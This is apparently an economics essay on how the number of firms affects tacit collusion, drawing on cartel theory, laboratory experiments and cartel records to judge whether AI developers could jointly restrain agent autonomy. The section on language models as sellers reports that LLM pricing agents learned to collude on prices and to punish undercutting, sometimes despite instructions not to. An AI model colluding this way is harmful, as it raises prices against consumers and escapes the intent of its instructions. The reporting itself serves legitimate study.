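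| Capacities | Largest firm's sales under the agreement | Its sales if it cheats | Its sales at full price in a price war | Critical discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 50, 50 | 33 | 50 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 70, 40, 40 | 47 | 70 | 20 | 0.47 |
| 90, 30, 30 | 60 | 90 | 40 | 0.60 |
| 120, 20, 10 | 77 | 100 | 70 | 0.77 |

The largest firm is the hardest to deter from cheating. In a price war, it can let its rivals undercut it and charge full price to the customers they have no capacity to serve. In a market of 100 customers, with capacities of 90, 30 and 30, the two small firms can together serve only 60, so the large firm keeps the other 40 whatever they do.

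Differences in capacity can matter more than the number of firms. When Nestlé bid for Perrier in 1992, the French bottled-water market had three main producers. Perrier could supply the whole market, and Nestlé and BSN could each supply about a third of it. On those figures, the critical discount factor was about 0.59. A merger of Nestlé and Perrier alone would have raised it to about 0.74, so collusion would have been harder with two firms than with three. Compte and colleagues add that making the merged firm sell capacity to a competitor, a common merger remedy, can make collusion easier because it makes the firms more equal.

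They also found an exception, where inequality can help sustain restraint if total capacity is more than twice the size of the market. Three firms with capacities of 100 each need a discount factor of 0.67, but firms with 200, 50 and 50 need only 0.50. The large firm can't use its extra capacity, and the small ones have less to gain by cheating.

If every firm could serve the whole market, the smallest firm would be the most tempted to cheat, because restraint lasts only if each firm's market share is at least 1 − δ, where δ is the discount factor. A developer with 5% of sales would need a discount factor of at least 0.95, whereas four equal firms would need 0.75. If the same developer had the computing power to serve only 10% of customers, cheating would at most double its sales, and a discount factor of 0.50 would be enough. Restraint therefore depends partly on whether a small AI developer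 could quickly rent a lot of computing power.

### Unequal costs and unequal patience

A firm with lower costs loses less in a price war. Suppose two firms sell to customers who will pay up to 1, and a unit costs one firm nothing and the other 0.4. In a price war the lower-cost firm charges just under 0.4 and takes every customer, so it earns about 0.4 per customer. If the firms split the market equally, the lower-cost firm needs a discount factor of at least 0.83 to keep to the agreement, and the other needs only 0.50. Giving the lower-cost firm 62.5% of sales brings both thresholds to 0.63, still above the 0.50 that two equal firms need. Compte and colleagues cite experiments by Mason, Phillips and Nowell in which pairs of players cooperated more often when their costs were equal.

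Impatience works in a similar way. Because each firm's share must be at least 1 − δ, a less patient firm needs a larger one. With four firms, three with a discount factor of 0.9 and one with 0.5, an equal split fails because the impatient firm needs half the market and gets a quarter. The agreement can still hold if that firm gets half and the others share the rest. If two of the four firms were that impatient, the required shares would add up to 120% and no split would work. *Collusive Price Leadership Among Firms with Different Discount Factors* (Liu, 2024) describes a path in which the less patient firms start with the largest share and gradually give it up to the more patient ones.

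Cartels can adjust market shares because they set quotas. AI developers who held back on autonomy would have no quotas to trade, since customers would still choose their own supplier. A developer that was short of cash or far behind would therefore have to accept whatever share it had, and restraint by all the developers would depend on its patience.

### Whether a firm joins at all

A firm that never joins an agreement cannot break it, and may do better than the firms that keep it. *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983) defines a group of firms as stable when no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. In the model, the members choose a price together and cut output to support it, while each outsider takes that price as given and sells as much as it likes.

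They work through a case in which unit costs rise with output. The table gives the profits for ten identical firms, scaled so that each earns 100 without a cartel.

| Members | Profit of each member | Profit of each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 100.0 |
| 2 | 101.0 | 102.0 |
| 3 | 102.3 | 104.7 |
| 4 | 104.2 | 108.5 |
| 9 | 125.4 | 157.2 |
| 10 | 133.3 | – |

A group of three among the ten firms is stable, even though outsiders always earn more than members. A member that left would lower the price and earn 102.0 instead of 102.3, and a fourth firm that joined would earn 104.2 instead of 104.7. If all ten firms were members, any one of them could raise its profit from 133.3 to 157.2 by leaving.

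In this example the stable group has three members whenever the industry has at least four firms. Three members out of four capture about half of the per-firm gain from a complete cartel, but three out of ten capture only 7%. The d'Aspremont paper leaves open whether other demand and cost curves give the same pattern. It also quotes Stigler's remark that promoters of mergers get "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation" from other firms.

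### Why four are few and six are many

In Selten's (1973) *A simple model of imperfect competition*, each firm first decides whether to join cartel negotiations, without knowing what the others will decide. The firms that join can then agree on output quotas, and finally every firm chooses its output. Selten assumed that firms cannot break a quota once they agree to it, so his result covers the decision to join but not cheating.

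In units where the profit on each item is 1 minus total output, a cartel of all n firms produces 1/2 and earns 1/4, so each firm gets 1/(4n). If one firm stays out, the others still do best to hold their joint output to 1/2. The outsider then produces 1/4, which lowers the profit on each item to 1/4, so it earns 1/16 however many firms are in the cartel. Joining is at least as good as staying out only if 1/(4n) is at least 1/16, which means there are four firms or fewer in total.

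In Selten's solution, a cartel always forms with two, three or four firms. With five, each firm negotiates with a probability of about 53%, and an effective cartel forms about 22% of the time. With six or more, one forms about 1% of the time or less.

The sharp drop depends on the firms being identical. With five firms, each member of a four-firm cartel would earn 0.031, more than the 0.028 it would earn with no cartel, but the outsider would earn 0.063. Every firm would rather be the outsider, and none has a better claim to that role. Unequal firms might settle who stays out more easily, because everyone can see who the leaders are. But members can gain very little from a cartel. In a market of ten firms, six could form one, but each would earn less than 1% more than with no cartel. Selten expected most markets to have some dividing line between few and many firms, though not necessarily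 at five.

### When outsiders enjoy the benefit free

Outsiders to a price cartel benefit from the higher price, while outsiders to an environmental treaty benefit from cleaner air or a healthier fish stock, from which nobody can exclude them. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, found that such treaties can do little when many countries share the resource, because no outside authority can force a country to join or stay.

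A paper from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) applies Barrett's model to ten identical countries. Each gains 10 from every unit of pollution that anyone cuts, and its own costs rise with the square of its cuts. Acting alone, each country cuts 40 units. Treaty members also count one another's gains, so four members would each cut 160.

Suppose one of the four leaves. It goes back to cutting 40, and the other three lower their cuts to 120 each. The leaver loses 2,400 in benefits because total cuts fall from 880 to 640, but it saves 3,000 by cutting less, so a treaty of four does not hold. With three members, the loss and the saving from leaving are both 1,600, so the treaty just holds. It raises the ten countries' combined net benefit from 38,000 to 57,200, against 200,000 if all ten cooperated.

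Repetition helps sustain cooperation less than the folk theorem suggests. In the FAO paper's example, rich countries pay poor ones to conserve species, and the benefit stays the same while the cost varies. Under grim trigger, a discount factor of 0.5 would sustain full cooperation among any number of these countries. But the paper considers only agreements that survive the temptation to renegotiate, and that temptation also weakens grim trigger among firms.

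| Cost of conservation | Most countries that can sustain full cooperation | Total gain from cooperation among 20 countries |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 1,823 |
| 1 | 7 | 124 |
| 0.1 | 23 | 1.7 |
| 0.01 | 71 | 0.02 |

When conservation is cheap, each country would do almost enough by itself, so a large treaty is easy to keep but adds almost nothing. When it is expensive, countries would gain a lot by cooperating, but each would also gain a lot by leaving. Only a severe punishment would deter them from leaving, and it would also hurt the countries that impose it. Barrett (1999), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, calls this result important but depressing.

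Later work mostly finds that only small groups are stable. Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis (2006), in *Stable International Environmental Agreements*, found that with more than four countries the stable treaty has two, three or four members, and that members' welfare is then close to its lowest. But Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long (2021), in *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation*, found that looser treaties, in which members cooperate only partially, can be large and can grow over time. Barrett also thinks that a treaty that requires little of everyone may do better than one that requires a lot of a few. For AI developers, that would favour a modest rule that all could accept, such as requiring approval for payments, over a halt that only two or three would join.

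Restraint on autonomy most resembles the environmental case when its main benefit is a lower chance of disaster. A developer that races still benefits from its rivals' restraint, and it also takes some of their customers. But in Barrett's model, the members' pollution cuts still count in full when an outsider cuts less than it should, whereas a single careless AI developer could cause the disaster that all the others were trying to prevent.

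If one developer racing is enough to cancel the whole safety benefit, nobody can free-ride on the others' restraint, because a developer that races loses the safety too. Holding back is then worthwhile only if everyone else also holds back and the developer values the safety more than the extra sales. The difficulty is then trusting the others to hold back, and a group of three leaders gains little from restraint while a fourth company races.

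Outside pressure can make larger groups possible. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, threatens trade restrictions against countries that stay out. Barrett argues that the threat is credible because, without it, production of the banned chemicals would move to those countries. The treaty also covers poorer countries' costs of joining. AI developers cannot easily impose such penalties on one another, though governments and large customers could.

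Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, the recruiting advantage would lead some outsiders to copy restraint without joining an agreement, at least where losing good engineers would hurt them more than adopting the practice.

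### How many frontier developers there are

Amodei writes of "a sizable number of actors" that can build powerful AI but doesn't say how many. The number depends on how far behind the leader a company can be and still be included.

| Definition | Developers | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Could have the strongest model after its next release | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | 3 |
| Leading American developers | The same three, Meta and SpaceXAI | 5 |
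| Within about a year of the leader, anywhere | The same five, and Chinese developers such as Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu | about 10 |

The narrowest count depends on judgement, since one strong release could add a company to it. The subscribers' lawsuit over an alleged joint slowdown names four companies, the first three and SpaceXAI. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has six corporate signatories, but one, Nvidia, mainly supplies chips to the other five.

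The two American followers are probably only months behind the leaders. Amodei estimates that Chinese models are usually 6 to 12 months behind at most. This is also a fair guide to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because Chinese developers release many of the best ones. An agreement among three companies could therefore leave about seven capable ones outside.

### What a fringe a few months behind does

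If the leaders stood still, outsiders would catch up within a year, and the leaders would then have little left to protect. As with the end of a boom, this does less damage to restraint if the date is uncertain. Suppose the outsiders have the same chance of catching up each month, and that once they do, restraint earns the leaders nothing more. In the price model with a monthly discount factor of 0.99, the limits on the number of leaders are as follows.

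| Average time until the fringe catches up | Limit if leaders respond to cheating after 1 month | Limit if they respond after 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 100 | 33 |
| 24 months | 19 | 6 |
| 12 months | 10 | 3 |
| 6 months | 5 | 2 |

With outsiders 6 to 12 months behind and a three-month response, only two or three leaders could sustain the restraint. That may be an overestimate, because a leader that cheats also stays ahead of the outsiders, which makes cheating more attractive than the model assumes.

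The leaders do not have to stop entirely, though. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier", Part 2*, gives the AI Futures Project's forecasts of the delays from milder restraint. Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve later ones. The project estimates that this would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. It estimates that Anthropic's 14-day version would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively, if it stayed in force throughout. These are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty.

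If the leaders are 6 to 12 months ahead, the longer wait would still leave them one to ten months ahead of a fringe that did not wait. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would need an international agreement. Amodei rejects a pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Both treat the fringe as the limit on how long the leaders can hold back alone.

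The fringe might also slow down when the leaders do, because followers would have less to copy from the leaders' products and published research. Amodei also wants the United States to keep restricting chip exports to China, which could lengthen the lead. Unlike the Montreal sanctions, however, those restrictions give a Chinese developer no reason to join if they apply whether or not it holds back.

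Open-weight models limit what the leaders can withhold. Anyone can download one and build an agent with no approval steps, and the developer cannot recall the model. Once such a model can do a job unsupervised, customers who don't want approvals can go elsewhere. The leaders' restraint on that job then protects the public only to the extent that their own agents would have been more dangerous.

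## Laboratory and simulated markets with two, three, four and more firms

In the formal models, anywhere from two to a hundred firms can hold back together. Since the 1960s economists have also studied the question in laboratories, where volunteers, usually students, play the firms. In each round every participant chooses a price or an output, and a computer works out the profits. Participants take home money based on their profits.

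An experimenter can add a firm to a laboratory or simulated market without changing the customers, costs or rules, whereas in a real industry the number of firms depends partly on entry costs.

### Quantity markets with two to five firms

When participants choose quantities, experimenters compare their total output with three reference levels. The lowest is full restraint, the middle is ordinary competition, and the highest is the output at which price equals cost and no firm makes a profit.

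In *Two are few and four are many*, Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2004) reviewed earlier experiments of this kind and ran new ones with two, three, four and five firms under the same rules. Pairs colluded to some extent, and groups of three tended to produce at the level of ordinary competition. Groups of four or five never colluded, and some of them pushed the price close to cost.

The formula for quantity markets does not predict such a sharp break, since the critical discount factor rises only from 0.53 with two firms to 0.61 with four. Most of these experiments run for a fixed number of rounds, so in theory restraint should unravel from the last round backwards whatever the number of firms. Pairs therefore cooperated more than the theory predicts. The experiments are better evidence of how easily people reach and keep an understanding than of how patient they need to be.

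*Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies* (Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr, 2018) pools published results and adds new experiments. The pooled studies show more tacit collusion with two firms than with three or four, according to *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* (Hanaki and Masiliūnas, 2021). In the new experiments, groups of three also colluded more than groups of four. The difference between two firms and larger groups is therefore well established, but there is less evidence for a difference between three and four.

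### Twelve hundred rounds

Most laboratory markets last a few dozen rounds, which may be too short for a larger group to learn to cooperate. Daniel Friedman, Steffen Huck and colleagues (2015) had groups of two and three play 1,200 rounds. Output was very competitive for the first 25 to 50 rounds and then slowly became more collusive.

*From Imitation to Collusion* (Oechssler, Roomets and Roth, 2015), a comment on that study, compared six pairs with six groups of four. Each round lasted four seconds, and participants kept the same partners throughout. They knew that the price fell as total output rose, but not the exact formula for profit. After each round they saw what every firm in their market had produced and earned.

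| Profit per firm per round | Two firms | Four firms |
|---|---|---|
| Full restraint | 1,225 | 613 |
| Ordinary competition | 1,089 | 392 |
| Average in rounds 1–400 | 885 | 123 |
| Average in rounds 401–800 | 1,098 | 205 |
| Average in rounds 801–1,200 | 1,135 | 222 |

By the last 400 rounds, the pairs had raised their profit above the ordinary competitive level by about a third of what full restraint would have added. The groups of four were still earning only 57% of the ordinary competitive profit. Three of the six pairs held output at the level of full restraint, and the other three settled near ordinary competition. One group of four came close to full restraint around round 800 and then fell back.

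The sample was small, with six markets of each size. Output in the groups of four stopped falling after about 600 rounds, so more time would probably not have lowered it further. The pairs took about 400 rounds to bring their output below the competitive level and keep it there. If a round corresponds to one major AI release and releases are quarterly, 400 rounds would take a century.

Seeing rivals' results may have made restraint harder for the larger groups. All firms in such a market sell at the same price, so as long as that price is above cost, the firm that produces most earns most. A participant who copies the most successful rival therefore raises output, and if everyone does so, the price falls towards cost. Oechssler and colleagues report that earlier short experiments had confirmed this prediction. AI developers might similarly copy a rival if they see its revenue jump after it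 loosens its agents' permissions.

### Price markets and sellers who never meet again

In *Price Competition and Market Concentration* (2000), Martin Dufwenberg and Uri Gneezy studied groups of two, three and four sellers, in which the seller with the lowest price took the whole market. In theory, two sellers are enough to bring the price down to about cost. In the experiment, prices stayed well above cost with two sellers, but came close to it with three or four once participants had some experience.

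Dufwenberg and Gneezy formed new groups after every round, so nobody could retaliate against a seller who had undercut them. The high prices among pairs were therefore not tacit collusion. A simpler explanation is that one low price is enough to undercut everyone else. If each seller independently asks a high price 70% of the time, all of them will do so in 49% of rounds with two sellers, 34% with three and 24% with four. So some of the difference between small and large groups appears even among strangers who will not meet again.

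Orzen (2007), in *Counterintuitive number effects in experimental oligopolies*, separated the two effects by using a market in which theory predicts higher prices with more sellers if they meet only once. This can happen when each seller has some loyal customers. With more rivals, a seller is less likely to have the lowest price and win the bargain hunters, so it earns more by charging its loyal customers a higher price.

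When Orzen rematched the sellers at random, the prediction held. When the same sellers met every round, pairs charged substantially more than randomly matched pairs did, while groups of four charged about the same as randomly matched groups of four. Groups of four no longer charged more than pairs, and towards the end of the experiment they charged less.

AI developers could face a similar tension if an accident at one harms each of the others by a fixed amount. A larger group would then gain more from restraint but might find it harder to sustain through repeated dealings.

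### Number of firms or size of the profits

Adding a firm to a standard quantity market also changes how much the firms gain by colluding and by cheating. Hanaki and Masiliūnas tried to separate the effect of the number of firms from the effect of these incentives. Their incentive index divides the gain from colluding, R − A, by the gain from cheating, D − R. In the standard market, the index is 0.89 for two firms and 0.64 for four.

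They then designed markets in which the index was 0.64 whether there were two, three or four firms, by making each firm's price depend on its rivals' average output instead of their total output. Across both designs, 360 participants played in fixed groups for 20 rounds. In the standard markets, pairs colluded more than groups of four, as usual. In the adjusted markets, the number of firms had no effect on average output or profit. Output varied more in the smaller markets, with more very collusive choices and more very competitive ones.

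This is strong evidence that, for up to four firms, the number matters mainly through its effect on profits. The number may still matter in practice, because adding a competitor to a real market usually changes profits. The experiment did not test groups larger than four.

According to Hanaki and Masiliūnas, participants in an older experiment by Isaac and Walker (1988) could contribute to a fund that benefited everyone in their group. Contributions fell when the group grew from four to ten people, but not when each person got back the same amount from every unit contributed, regardless of group size. Safety from a shared disaster resembles such a fund. For AI developers, the experiments suggest asking first how an extra competitor would change R, A and D.

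### Talking, targeted punishment and monitoring

In the experiments described so far, the firms could not talk. Miguel Fonseca and Hans-Theo Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, compared markets where two to eight firms set prices, with and without communication. Talking raised profits for every number of firms, and medium-sized groups gained the most. Pairs probably gained less because they can often cooperate without talking, and the largest groups because they struggle to cooperate even when they can talk. Groups also continued to collude after the experimenters stopped letting them communicate.

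In the later study by Fonseca, Li and Normann, silent pairs colluded more easily than silent groups of four or six. Some participants could exchange written messages, and among them the number of firms made no significant difference to collusion. The messages were not binding, so a participant could agree to a low output and then produce more. The finding that four firms are too many to collude therefore applies to firms that stay silent.

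Laboratory participants can usually either chat freely or not at all. AI developers fall somewhere in between. Their executives give interviews about pacing and sign joint statements, but antitrust law may limit what they can settle in private. The effect of public statements alone remains uncertain because experiments usually don't isolate it.

Retaliation in these markets also hurts firms that did not cheat, since a firm that produces more to punish a cheat lowers the price for everybody. In *Collusion among Many Firms*, Catherine Roux and Christian Thöni (2015) let participants punish a particular competitor instead. Firms with this option established and sustained collusion, and the effect was stronger in larger groups. This reverses the usual result that collusion is harder with more firms, perhaps because a cheat in a larger group has more rivals who can punish it.

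An open race on autonomy would punish every developer at once. Targeted punishment would need someone who can hurt a single developer, such as a large customer that cancels its contract or a supplier that withholds computing power. If Roux and Thöni's result carries over to AI developers, a group of six with targeted punishment could be more stable than a group of three without it.

Monitoring also affects how well sellers collude. Keppo and colleagues tested this with AI agents as sellers. The condition for random detection, written for two firms in terms of R, A and D, is

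δ ≥ (D − R)/(D − R + ρ(R − A))

where ρ is the probability that a firm's rival notices its cheating. In the two-firm example, the threshold rises from 0.56 if the rival always notices to 0.71 if it notices half the time and 0.83 if it notices a quarter of the time.

In the experiment, both sellers saw their own results, but only one saw the other's past prices. Prices ended up 7% above the competitive level, compared with 22% when both saw each other's past prices. In one typical run, the seller with less information held its price at 1.60, while the better-informed seller tried to raise prices, then settled at 1.55.

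If outside evaluators have full access only at Anthropic, an uninspected rival has the higher threshold. Keppo and colleagues did not test two sellers who both lacked the data, so their experiment cannot show whether unequal information is worse than equally poor information.

### Programs that learn to set prices

Some sellers already let software set their prices, and economists can run simulated markets for far more rounds than people would play. The best-known study is *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), by Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari and colleagues. Its simulated sellers used Q-learning, in which a program estimates how profitable each price is in each situation, occasionally tries a random price, and updates its estimates from the results. Nobody told the programs to cooperate and they could not communicate, but they still learned to charge more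 than the competitive price, to punish a seller that undercut them, and then to return to the high price.

With two sellers, the programs gained about 85% of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring. That share fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four. Huck and colleagues saw collusion among people collapse as sellers were added, but among the programs it only weakened.

A pair of programs took around 1.5 million rounds to reach high prices, according to *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026). *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) notes a dispute over what such results mean, because programs that stop experimenting too early can get stuck at high prices without any threat keeping them there.

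Luo and colleagues studied a more realistic case, in which two programs train in advance and then compete against an unfamiliar opponent for a limited time. When costs were equal, every type of program they tested had at least one equilibrium with collusion. When costs differed, sensible strategy choices by both sides suppressed much of the collusion. Calvano and colleagues had found that collusion survived cost differences, but their two sellers used identical programs.

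*How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (Wang and Wu, 2026) proves that one family of learning rules always leads to collusion in quantity markets if the firms are patient enough, remember enough and observe one another accurately enough. The proof covers any finite number of firms, but it concerns the very long run.

Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan (2025), in *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems*, ask what happens when one seller stops colluding. In their model, the lowest price wins the market, and one seller switches to a simple strategy that earns about as much over time as the best fixed price would have. If that seller had been earning no more than the median profit, the average market price falls to at most (ln N + 1)/N of its highest possible level, where N is the number of sellers. That limit is 85% of the highest level with two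 sellers, 60% with four and 33% with ten.

A single independent seller therefore does more damage in a larger group. But if the others recognise which seller has left and adapt, the price can stay high however many sellers there are. AI developers would similarly need to decide in advance whether one company's refusal ends the restraint for everyone.

### Language models as sellers

A language model, the kind of AI system behind a chatbot, can set prices from written instructions without millions of practice rounds. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer told two agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4 to maximise long-run profit over 300 rounds, and let them see recent prices and their own short notes. The agents soon charged more than the competitive price.

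The wording of the instructions changed how much more the agents charged. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes two versions, one that emphasised avoiding actions that would undermine profitability and one that mentioned aggressive pricing and the extra sales that undercutting a competitor can bring.

Keppo and colleagues varied the number of sellers from two to five, using copies of one open-weight model from DeepSeek. They told every agent to use a discount factor of 0.95 and ran each market ten times. They report all prices as percentages above 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price falls as sellers join, so their figure of 3% for five sellers understates how far prices were above the competitive level. The table shows the competitive and monopoly prices for each number of sellers, calculated from their demand formula.

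| Sellers | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Average price reached | Share of the gap between them | Rounds until prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 1.80 | 73% | 195 |
| 3 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 100% | 208 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 1.63 | 42% | 542 |
| 5 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 1.51 | 26% | not within 1,000 |

Measured this way, five sellers ended up about 15% above their own competitive price. The figure of 1.51 is the average of the lowest price in the final round, because prices never settled. Three sellers did better than two, which does not fit the usual pattern. The monopoly price with three sellers is exactly 2.00, and the agents may have found a round number easier to agree on.

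Impatience does not explain why groups of four and five did worse. By the general condition, two sellers in this market need a discount factor of about 0.39 to sustain the monopoly price and five need about 0.62, both far below the agents' 0.95. The reasons the agents wrote for their prices became more defensive as sellers joined, and agents in groups of five cited the risk of being undercut. These reasons may not reflect how a model reached its price, but they fit Farrell's view that firms find it harder to reach an understanding than to keep one.

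Lee tested the cheapest model from each of four companies, always in markets with four sellers, and ran every market 20 times, with 200 rounds each time. When all four sellers used Anthropic's Claude, they gained 79% of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring, compared with 72% for Google's Gemini and 24% for DeepSeek's model. Four sellers using OpenAI's GPT gained none of it, because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and never settled. On the same measure, the four sellers in Keppo and colleagues' experiment gained about 57%.

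Whether four sellers are few enough to collude depends on which model sets the prices. These results describe how the models behave as sellers and don't predict how the companies that built them would treat one another.

### Sellers that differ

Keppo and colleagues found that some differences between sellers weaken collusion much more than others. When one agent was patient and the other cared only about the current round, prices were 10% above the competitive level instead of 22%. When they paired a language model with a Q-learning program, prices never settled within 1,000 rounds. A larger and a smaller model from the same family still raised prices to 21% above the competitive level, but took more than twice as long to do so. The larger model set a steady price early, and the smaller one learned to follow.

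Lee also ran markets that mixed his four models. Markets that included Gemini were more collusive than expected from the single-model markets, because Gemini opened with the highest price. Markets with Claude were less collusive, because Claude followed its rivals' prices down. When two of the four sellers ran on GPT, prices never settled. The market with one seller from each company was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market.

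In mixed markets, Gemini raised the price for everyone but earned less than Claude or DeepSeek's model. Its rivals priced a few cents below it, and once prices had settled, it responded to only about one in five new undercuts. Firms outside a cartel also earn more than its members in the d'Aspremont model. A developer that is first to hold back on autonomous agents and rarely retaliates could end up in the same position.

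Differences between the sellers mattered less in other experiments with two sellers. Lee describes a 2026 study in which Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran quantity markets with models from three companies. Pairs of models from different companies colluded about as much as pairs from the same company.

Results also differ on whether written instructions can prevent collusion. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found that prohibiting collusion in the instructions did not reduce it, but outside enforcement did. When Keppo and colleagues told OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to avoid collusion, two patient sellers cut their prices almost to cost. The experiments used different models and markets, and either could explain the conflicting results.

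Deshpande and Jacobson (2026), in *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, gave language models control of firms of unequal size, which chose how much to produce and how much to invest in lowering costs. With five such firms, the four largest held back and the price stayed above the competitive level, even though the smallest produced more than its competitive amount. The price fell to the competitive level when only the largest few firms were made to maximize their immediate profit in each round, so restraint in this market depended on those firms.

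People do not always want a collusive program to set their prices. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, 300 participants played in pairs, and some could use a program that had already learned to charge the monopoly price and punish undercutting. Between 45% and 86% of these chose to use it, depending on the treatment and the game, but fewer did so over time. Participants also undercut the program or overrode its suggestions. By the fifth and last game, prices were lower in markets where the program was available than in markets where people had to set prices themselves.

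### From laboratory prices to AI autonomy

The participants in these experiments risk very little. In the 1,200-round study they earned about €17.70 on average for a session of up to two hours. It is unclear whether executives would cooperate more or less than students. Hanaki and Masiliūnas mention an experiment by Waichman and colleagues (2014) in which pairs colluded more often than groups of three, but the difference was not significant among managers. Although this is only one result, it is a reason not to treat the student figures as precise.

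Collusion in laboratory markets is also profitable by design, because the experimenter chooses payoffs in which R is higher than A. Nobody has established that R is higher than A for AI developers.

Some features of the experiments probably make cooperation look harder than it would be for AI developers. Many participants are strangers who cannot talk, whereas the leading developers know one another, read each other's safety policies and hire each other's staff. Developers could also hold back for reasons other than profit, and experiments that pay only for profit cannot measure how much this would help.

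Other features make cooperation look easier. Prices and quantities are measured on a common scale, which autonomy lacks. Firms in a laboratory market usually start equal, and no new firm enters halfway through. Simulated sellers are often copies of one program, which makes it easier for each to predict the others.

The largest difference between laboratory markets and AI development is that a laboratory seller can raise its price again after a price cut, and no seller builds a lead that the others cannot match. In the 1,200-round experiments, even the pairs that learned to hold back did so only after competing hard for hundreds of rounds. AI developers that followed the same path would have released the agents they raced to build before learning restraint, perhaps as open-weight models.

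## What the records of real cartels show

In laboratory experiments, groups of four or more firms rarely hold back from competing unless they can talk. Real cartels usually have more than four members, and many last for years. Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in *What Determines Cartel Success?*, reviewed statistical samples of cartels and histories of nineteen industries. The average cartel lasted between 3.7 and 10 years, depending on the sample, but individual cartels varied far more. Producers of the pesticide aluminium phosphide gave up their cartel after eleven months, while the De Beers diamond cartel ran for a century before its first breakdown.

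*Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2010) uses a newer sample of 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. These cartels lasted 8.1 years and had 7.4 members on average, and the largest had 35 members.

Older American samples, drawn from price-fixing prosecutions, also contain many cartels with more than four members.

| Sample | Average number of firms | Median number of firms | Cartels with fewer than ten firms | Cartels that used a trade association |
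|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hay and Kelley (1974) | 7.3 | 7 | 79% | 29% |
| Fraas and Greer (1977) | 16.7 | 8 | 60% | 36–39% |
| Posner (1970) | 29.1 | 6–10 | 64% | 44% |

A few conspiracies with dozens of members raise the last two averages, and Hay and Kelley's average leaves out four cases with 50 or more members. Trade associations took part mainly when the conspiracy was large. Among 42 international cartels prosecuted in the 1990s, an industry association or a national government helped run every one with more than about six members.

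### Do larger cartels fail sooner?

None of the studies in the 2006 survey found that extra members significantly shortened a cartel's life. In Posner's sample, 52% of the 79 cartels with ten or fewer firms lasted at least six years, compared with 64% of the 28 larger ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance in samples this small. In Dick's study of legal American export cartels, those with more members lasted significantly longer. Hay and Kelley found no clear pattern because most of their cartels were of similar size, but the longest-lived ones were mostly in markets that a few firms dominated.

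For the 81 recent cartels, Levenstein and Suslow estimated how much each characteristic multiplies the risk that a surviving cartel will end in a given year, so 2 means twice the risk and 0.5 means half. They separated cartels that authorities broke up from those that ended because of members' own decisions or growing competition from outsiders. The second group includes cartels that ended when a member confessed in return for leniency.

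| Characteristic | Risk of ending without a push from authorities | Risk of being broken up by authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Each extra member | 0.94 (no clear effect) | 1.03 (no clear effect) |
| A trade association helps run the cartel | 0.22 | 2.52 |
| Members compensate one another for sales over quota | 0.14 | not estimated |
| Members have retaliated against a cheat | 4.11 | 0.39 |
| One member's income does not cover its interest payments | 3.41 | not estimated |

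The estimated effect of extra members is imprecise. Within the margin of error, a ten-member cartel could face anywhere from about a quarter to one and a half times the yearly risk of a three-member one. The sample shows no sign that larger cartels are more fragile, but it cannot rule out a moderate effect.

A trade association seems to make a cartel more stable, but it also leaves a paper trail that helps authorities find the cartel. The figure for retaliation can fit the theory that the threat of punishment sustains cartels, because if the threat works, firms carry it out only when they wrongly suspect cheating. Nearly all 81 cartels could threaten retaliation, but only 19% retaliated, and they often did so because members disagreed about the terms. When the pipe maker Løgstør refused terms that the industry leader ABB proposed, for example, prices in major markets fell by 20%. Such disputes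 could cause both the retaliation and the later collapse.

The figure for interest payments supports the earlier point that restraint depends on the member with the least cash. Market interest rates made no difference in this sample, but Levenstein and Suslow found otherwise in *Price-Fixing Hits Home*. They studied more than 500 American cartels prosecuted between 1961 and 2013 and found more breakups when real interest rates were high, as the theory predicts.

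### What ended the cartels

| Main cause of the breakup | Cartels | Average life in years |
|---|---|---|
| Authorities acted on a tip, a whistleblower or their own inquiries | 29 | 8.2 |
| A member asked for amnesty | 17 | 10.3 |
| Authorities followed a lead from another cartel | 13 | 8.8 |
| A customer complained | 7 | 4.0 |
| Firms outside the cartel grew | 7 | 6.4 |
| Members cheated | 6 | 7.7 |
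| Unknown | 2 | 4.5 |

The 81 cartels operated for a combined 654 years, so cheating ended fewer than one cartel per hundred years of operation. Many others kept operating despite some cheating throughout.

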